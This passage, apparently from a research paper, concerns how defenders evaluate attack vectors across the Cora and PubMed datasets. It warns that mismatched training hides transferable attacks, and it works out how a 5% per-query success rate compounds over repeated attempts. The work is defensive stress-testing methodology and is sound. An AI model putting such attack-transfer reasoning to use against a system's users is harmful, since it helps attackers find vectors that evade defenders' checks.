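Mismatched training can also make a system look safer. A defender who compared the two vectors on Cora would keep the unrestricted one as the stronger attack. If they then tried it on PubMed, they would conclude that attacks don't transfer, even though the vector they discarded removes 22% of the accuracy there. Defenders should therefore choose attacks by their success in domains that the attacker did not train on, and compare each one with a matched attack and an unoptimised one on the same queries. Even a low success rate can matter if the attacker reaches many users. An attack that works on 5%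 of queries has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.
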